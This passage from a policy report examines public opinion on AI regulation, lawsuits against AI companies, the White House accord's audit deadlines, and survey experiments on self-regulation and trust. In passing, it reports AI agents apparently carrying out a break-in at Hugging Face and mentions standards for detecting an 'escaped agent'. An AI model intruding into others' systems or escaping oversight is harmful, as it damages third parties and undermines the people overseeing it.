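The most useful guide to how much voters cared about AI is a survey of 1,502 registered voters published on 16 September 2026, two weeks before the accord. In *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026), Gold reports that Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. Half of the voters thought AI was moving too fast, but AI came last among the 13 issues they considered.

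The sponsor was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and lost a race for Congress after the AI industry campaigned against him. If the question used the same contrast as Gold's summary, its wording favoured the answer it got, since hardly anyone is likely to choose billionaires over the public. The ranking is more credible because it went against the sponsor's interest.

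The two results are compatible, because someone can think the public should decide about AI and still vote on the price of food. This attitude is close to acquiescence, and it gives politicians considerable freedom to leave the companies alone. It may not last, because an issue can quickly become more important to voters once it affects them directly. The survey may also understate how much AI already affects votes, since a resident who opposes a data centre because of electricity bills might count that as a worry about the cost of living.

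In October the Associated Press and the research centre NORC reported that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast. The difference between this majority and the half of voters in September may not mean that concern had grown despite the accord, because the September survey covered only registered voters and came from a different pollster. To measure the accord's effect, a pollster would need to have asked the same question in the same way shortly before and after 29 September. Even then, the result would include the effect of any incident between the two surveys.

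### Lawsuits, inquiries and the November statement

Institutions' hostile reaction also began before the accord. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. According to the Associated Press, Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

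The suit shows a difficulty with Trump's idea that the companies will police each other. Antitrust law had already limited the penalties that American chemical makers could impose on members of their safety programme. AI companies that jointly punished a careless rival could face the same problem, particularly if doing so kept a product off the market. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

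The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, had begun an inquiry in the summer. CBS News reported in mid-October that the agency had confirmed issuing subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. According to Axios, Anthropic acknowledged that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models. Although the accord has no penalties, a company that misleads customers about its safety measures may still be breaking existing law.

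OpenAI faced suits over the Hugging Face break-in itself. By the end of September, lawyers had filed a class action in San Francisco under California's computer fraud law. Duball reports that they argued OpenAI could not excuse itself by saying the agents had acted autonomously. The state of California also sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

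OpenAI responded publicly that it had become more careful. The day before the accord, it halted the release of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman said the company was "pacing our progress", which sometimes meant not training a model at all. Even if OpenAI is more careful now, that does not show whether its safeguards were adequate in July. A court can require documents and testimony on that question, but the accord gives no outsider that power.

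On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. By 24 November they counted more than 1,000 signatures. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

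Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, which ranked Anthropic ahead of its competitors in its July index. The two judgements are compatible, because the safest company in an industry can still be unsafe. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, an Anthropic competitor, but the signers are too varied for that to explain the statement. Anthropic gave its main defence in February, when it argued against pausing alone. The statement's supporters can reply that every company in a race could make the same argument.

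None of these events was clearly a backlash against the accord itself. The trade commission's inquiry and the antitrust suit both came before it. California sued afterwards, but over an event in July, and the November statement relied partly on a decision made in February. The accord neither caused these disputes nor calmed them. Since it had produced no audits by then, people who already distrusted the companies had little reason to change their minds.

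### What the deadlines could reveal

A company can meet most of the December and January deadlines without becoming any safer, because hiring an auditor and convening a board committee can be formalities. The choice of auditor will be more informative. If all six companies name their auditors, publish the terms and explain how they handled conflicts of interest, outsiders will at least be able to judge the arrangement. If the names or terms stay private, the public will be asked to trust auditors whose independence is in dispute.

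The minimum internal standards due on 31 January could be useful too, but only if the companies publish them. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries a Reuters report, quotes a White House statement that the controls will monitor "critical areas" and ensure that models do not enter systems in unexpected ways. A standard that set a time limit for detecting an escaped agent and specified who must then shut it down would give an auditor something to test. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has yet defined the critical areas. He also reports that the task force will communicate with the companies through their own association, the Frontier Model Forum.

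The task force's 120 days run out on about 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last of the deadlines, so its leaders should know by then which companies met them. If one did not, they could name it publicly or recommend a law. If they do neither, the other five will learn that a company can miss a deadline without consequences.

The companies have set no date for an auditor to finish its work. The first real evidence about how candid auditors can be may therefore come from METR's reports on Anthropic, which began before the December deadlines and do not depend on them. A report that identified a serious fault and appeared with few redactions would answer some of METR's critics, provided METR kept its access. A favourable report would be harder to interpret, because it could reflect either a safe company or a timid evaluator.

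## What surveys and experiments show about self-regulation and trust

In real cases, outside checks, public reports and penalties tend to be introduced together, often soon after a scandal, so it is hard to tell which changed people's minds. Survey experiments can separate their effects. Researchers randomly assign people to read slightly different descriptions of an arrangement and then compare their answers. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance can explain, the descriptions must have caused the difference.

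Many of the most useful experiments concern environmental rules rather than dangerous technologies. Several took place in Switzerland, where citizens regularly vote on detailed policies.

### Can a voluntary code head off a law?

Critics often accuse companies of adopting weak voluntary rules to avoid stronger laws. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether this tactic works by describing voluntary environmental programmes to voters, activists and government officials. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, including the activists, who might be expected to recognise the tactic. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. If the same is true of AI, the White House accord would probably have reduced pressure for a law more had Microsoft and Amazon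 also signed it.

In *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2020) surveyed 1,564 Swiss voters about how Swiss companies behave in other countries, the subject of a national referendum. About 60% initially supported state intervention. Corporate self-regulation lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially.

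*Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava 2022) offers a simple model of why this happens. In this model, people want a new law more if they expect it to achieve a lot, and less if they expect further improvements to be expensive. When companies seem to have made the easy improvements already, a law can achieve less and each further step costs more. Someone can reason this way without thinking that companies have any right to write the rules, so when a code reduces demand for a law, people may only be acquiescing to it.

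The model also predicts that people will want a law again once they stop believing in the code. Kolcava tested this prediction with 2,112 Swiss voters. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Others read about voluntary efforts by supermarkets to cut plastic waste, or by car importers to sell cleaner cars. Some of these people then read a magazine-style article accusing the companies of greenwashing (exaggerating how green they are).

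Compared with the neutral text, the accusation lowered people's belief in the effectiveness of the voluntary measures by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale. It also raised agreement, by 0.48 points, that protecting the environment was against the companies' economic interest. But it barely changed support for compulsory reporting, or for a law to cut the use of disposable products or petrol and diesel cars.

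One reason may be that support for a law on disposable products was already high. People on the political right, who were less supportive of regulation to begin with, responded more to the accusation. American support for regulating AI may also have little room to grow, since a large majority of respondents to the Quinnipiac poll already wanted independent safety standards. A new scandal could make people think much worse of the companies without making them much more likely to want a law.

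### Who decides and who checks

The most detailed test of the features of self-regulation comes from *Citizen preferences on private-public co-regulation in environmental governance* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2021). In its conjoint experiment, 1,941 Swiss voters saw five pairs of hypothetical policies and chose one from each pair. Half the voters compared policies on investments that damage the climate, and the rest compared policies on pesticides. The policies varied at random in four features: who decided on the measures, whether companies reported publicly, who checked the reports, and when the government would step in if companies missed the target.

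| Feature | Version | How often respondents chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Companies alone | 32% |
| | Parliament alone | 43% |
| | Companies and parliament | 53% |
| | Companies, parliament and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) | 65% |
| Who checks companies' reports | Nobody | 37% |
| | NGOs | 50% |
| | Federal officials | 52% |
| | Both | 60% |
| Reporting | Public instead of confidential | 13 points more often |
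| Binding rules if companies fail | By 2045, instead of never | 5 points more often |
| | By 2035, instead of never | 12 points more often |
| | By 2025, instead of never | 18 points more often |

Respondents had to choose one of the two policies, so the average is 50% by design. The 32% for companies alone means that respondents usually preferred the other policy when one of the pair left decisions to companies. It is not the share of Swiss voters who approve of self-regulation.

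The results support co-regulation more than pure state control. Parliament acting alone did worse than parliament working with companies, presumably because respondents thought the companies had useful knowledge. Respondents also rated the more inclusive policies as more effective and closer to what society wants. But the experiment included only organised groups such as NGOs, not a panel of ordinary residents like the Cambridge review board. The government had also set the targets in advance, so participants in the hypothetical process could influence only how to reach them. Critics of Asilomar wanted the public to have a say in the goals as well.

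Openness mattered less than monitoring. A policy with confidential reports could still be among the most popular if it had both kinds of monitor and an early deadline for binding rules. Inspections in the American nuclear industry are similar in some ways, since the operators' institute keeps its findings secret but a federal regulator can shut a plant. The Swiss result suggests people may tolerate such secrecy if they know about the regulator.

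Broader participation can make it slightly less clear whom voters should blame. In a second experiment with the same voters, Kolcava and colleagues described a policy designed by either parliament or a commission of business and NGO representatives. Parliament approved the policy in both cases. When the commission had designed it, respondents were about 5 percentage points less likely to name parliament among those most responsible for the result.

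### Listening and candour

Claims about fair procedure usually draw on the work of the psychologist Tom Tyler. Abiri cites his finding that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities explain them clearly and in a way that signals neutrality, respect and a willingness to listen. Much of Tyler's research concerned police and courts, which have legal authority over the people they deal with. AI companies have no such authority, so his results may not apply to them.

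Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993), in *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, tested how an agency's responsiveness affects people's sense of danger. They wrote fictional news stories in which an agency either responded to residents' worries or ignored them. In the first two of three experiments, readers rated the risk higher when the story described public meetings full of distrust and controversy, although the information about the hazard was the same. But the stories varied both the agency's behaviour and the residents' anger, so readers may have disliked how the agency behaved or taken the anger as a sign of danger.

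The evidence on openness is mixed. Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, surveyed 393 student nurses and found that open communication about the dangers of their work was important for building trust in the people who managed those dangers. The nurses faced the risks themselves and could use the information to protect themselves, so they resemble the laboratory technicians in Cambridge more than the residents nearby. By contrast, the Swedish political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht has found in experiments on health care priorities that openness can lower acceptance. This is plausible because someone who sees how officials rationed treatment has more to object to than someone who hears only the result.

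Admitting an error is harder than warning of a danger. Nurses can handle a drug more carefully once they know it is hazardous, but hearing that managers stored it wrongly last year also shows them that the managers are fallible. Whether the managers' honesty makes up for that probably depends on how people weigh bad news and what they already thought of the managers.

### Bad news and good news

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. His evidence came from an experiment in which 103 college students rated how much each of 45 imaginary news items about a nuclear plant in their community would raise or lower their trust in its management. Bad news affected trust far more than good news did. The only good news that had much influence was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had legal authority to close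 the plant.

That result fits the preference for outside enforcement in the Swiss experiment. But the students were predicting their own reactions, and people may predict badly. The comparison also depended on which items Slovic used. Bad news about a nuclear plant tends to be a specific event, such as an accident, while good news is often a general policy, such as a training programme.

White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, reanalysed Slovic's data and found that the gap between the effects of good and bad news on trust was smaller for policies than for events. They repeated the result for nuclear power with new items, and found an even smaller gap for pharmaceuticals, which they treated as the less risky industry. Good policies by drug companies affected trust more than bad ones did.

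Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) report two surveys about nuclear power and food in *New Information and Social Trust*. After both good and bad news, people who already distrusted an industry reported less trust in it than people who already trusted it. Those who distrusted nuclear power also considered bad news more informative than good news.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, applied the same idea to GM food in a survey of 396 people in Britain. Bad news again had more effect overall, but people with clear views for or against GM food mostly interpreted events to fit those views. Since more of the British public opposed GM food than supported it, this could make bad news more influential overall even if nobody was especially sensitive to it. Only people with intermediate attitudes gave more weight to the bad news.

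When people start with a good opinion, trust is therefore less fragile than Slovic suggested, which may be why the scandals at Bristol and in Hyde hardly affected trust in British doctors. If a company that people already distrust discloses a failure, its critics will probably take that as confirmation of their view, and if it publishes a favourable audit, they may dismiss it. The company has most to gain or lose among undecided people, who are also most influenced by bad news. This gives companies a reason to hide their mistakes, unless they expect someone else to reveal them.

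Participants in the 2004 survey considered four measures particularly important for keeping their trust in the regulation of GM crops: labels, public consultation, a test that could detect GM produce, and company liability for damage. Labels and the test would let people find out what they were eating without relying on anyone's word.

### Is trust a cause or a result?

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, asked whether people might first reject a technology and then lose trust in the institution. Scholars who blame backlash on bad procedure usually assume that the loss of trust comes first.

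On the causal account, a resident of the imaginary drone city from the start of this report decides that the inspectors are reliable, concludes that drones are fairly safe and useful, and therefore accepts them. On the rival account, which Poortinga and Pidgeon call associationist, she already likes the drones because they bring her groceries. This general liking leads her to tell a pollster that the risks are small, the benefits are large and the inspectors can be trusted.

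Poortinga and Pidgeon compared these accounts using three sets of British data on GM food and found that the associationist account fitted better. People's general good or bad feeling about GM food accounted for much of the relationship between perceived risk, perceived benefit, trust in regulation and acceptance. They concluded that trust reflected how acceptable people found the food rather than causing them to accept it.

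If they are right, much of the evidence for the procedural explanation is ambiguous. Participants in the European focus groups on GM crops talked at length about untrustworthy institutions. They may have disliked GM crops because they distrusted the institutions, or they may have disliked the crops for other reasons and judged the institutions accordingly. In the second case, more independent regulators might have earned better ratings from people who already approved of GM food without changing many other minds.

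The surveys do not settle the matter because they measured people's answers at a single time, and a statistical model can fit such data well but have the causal order wrong. Nor does the finding explain where the general feeling came from. In Sandman and colleagues' study, readers with the same facts about a hazard rated it differently depending on what they read about an agency's behavior, so conduct can affect perceptions of risk. Shipping unlabelled soya to Europe could have created a dislike that later influenced people's opinions of everything connected with it. Poortinga and Pidgeon's result is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that better procedure can rescue a technology people already dislike than against the idea that better procedure at the start would have prevented the dislike.

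Measuring trust before an event helps to establish which came first, the trust or the response to risk. In *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) cite research in which trust in experts and decision-makers five months before the Fukushima accident predicted how people responded to nuclear risk afterwards. That trust cannot have been a reaction to the accident, although both the trust and the later response could have come from a long-standing opinion of nuclear power.

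Pauer and colleagues also retested a common explanation of why people rely on experts. An influential study published in 2000 had suggested that people use trust to make up for missing knowledge. In that study, 90 students rated 25 hazards, and those who trusted the authorities saw less risk only where they felt they knew little. Pauer and colleagues repeated the study with 1,070 people and 33 hazards, and their results contradicted the earlier finding.

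In further, unplanned analyses, trust in authorities seemed to matter more when people felt they had too little personal control over a hazard. This needs another test because the participants were mostly young and many were students, but the result is consistent with British shoppers' acceptance of the labelled GM tomato paste.

### Experiments on who should govern AI

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment from December 2025 that asked 14,239 people in Brazil, Britain, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States for their views on proposals to regulate AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied in whether safety or innovation came first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

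Putting safety first made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal, while putting government in charge instead of companies added only about 3 points. People in Britain, China, Germany and the United States preferred government, but Brazilians slightly preferred the companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. For AI at work, respondents across the seven countries had no clear preference between government and companies. When respondents rated each proposal separately, even proposals that put companies in charge scored above the middle of the scale.

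The purpose of the rules mattered about four times as much as who ran them, which counts against the view that the public cares most about who has the right to make the rules. Who ran them made a larger difference in the Swiss experiment, where parliament and companies, each acting alone, were 11 points apart. The AI proposals also left out mixed arrangements and independent experts, the first choice in the Navigator poll, so some respondents may have disliked both options.

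People who trusted technology companies were not significantly less likely to want AI regulated. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, did find that people who trusted AI companies wanted less regulation, but the link between trust and support for stronger rules disappeared once the analysis accounted for how risky people thought AI was. Neither result is experimental, but both suggest that a company could become more trusted without reducing demand for legal regulation, unless people also came to think its products were safer.

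*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes an experiment on companies' safeguards against an unusual danger, the suffering of an AI system. Respondents imagined working at a technology company and coming to believe that its most advanced model had feelings. Of the 250 members of the public who learned nothing more, 34% opposed the project, compared with 60% of the 258 who learned that the company had no such safeguards. People evidently care whether safeguards exist, but they might react differently when the possible victims are human and the only evidence of a safeguard is the company's word.

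*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside audits of AI companies, cites polling in which Americans preferred independent expert evaluation to self-assessment, and even to direct testing by government. The polling shows who people want to do the checking, but not whether a favourable audit would make them trust a company more, particularly if the company had chosen and paid the auditor. None of these AI studies gave people an audit report, a company pledge or the verdict of a citizens' panel and then measured their trust in the company. METR's reports on Anthropic would suit such an experiment. Researchers could show some people a critical report and others a favourable one, and vary who was said to have paid for it.

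### Survey answers and real votes

In November 2020, Switzerland held a binding vote on the issue the 2020 study had asked about. A narrow majority of voters, 50.7%, supported making Swiss companies liable for harm abroad, compared with about 60% who had supported state intervention in the survey. The proposal failed because most of the cantons, the Swiss states, voted against it. The ballot question was more specific than the survey's, and a long campaign took place between the survey and the vote.

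The campaign also gave voters months of argument from both sides, whereas Kolcava's respondents could move on from the greenwashing article after 20 seconds. A single short text may have less effect than repeated news coverage, or its effect may fade within a week. The experiment measured opinion only right after respondents read the article, so it could not distinguish these possibilities.

Respondents in a conjoint experiment also see every feature of a policy. In real life, few people know who checks an industry or whether its reports are public. In 2005, about half the British public wrongly believed that doctors already had regular assessments. An independent monitor can therefore make a policy much more popular in an experiment but have little effect in real life if hardly anyone has heard of the monitor.

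Averages can also miss the people who start a backlash. The Somerville residents who opposed the Genetics Institute's laboratory, for example, were far too few to affect a national survey. Based on his own results, Kolcava similarly recommends keeping petitions and organised campaigns as a check on companies, because accusations against companies are unlikely to shift broad public opinion enough to produce a law.
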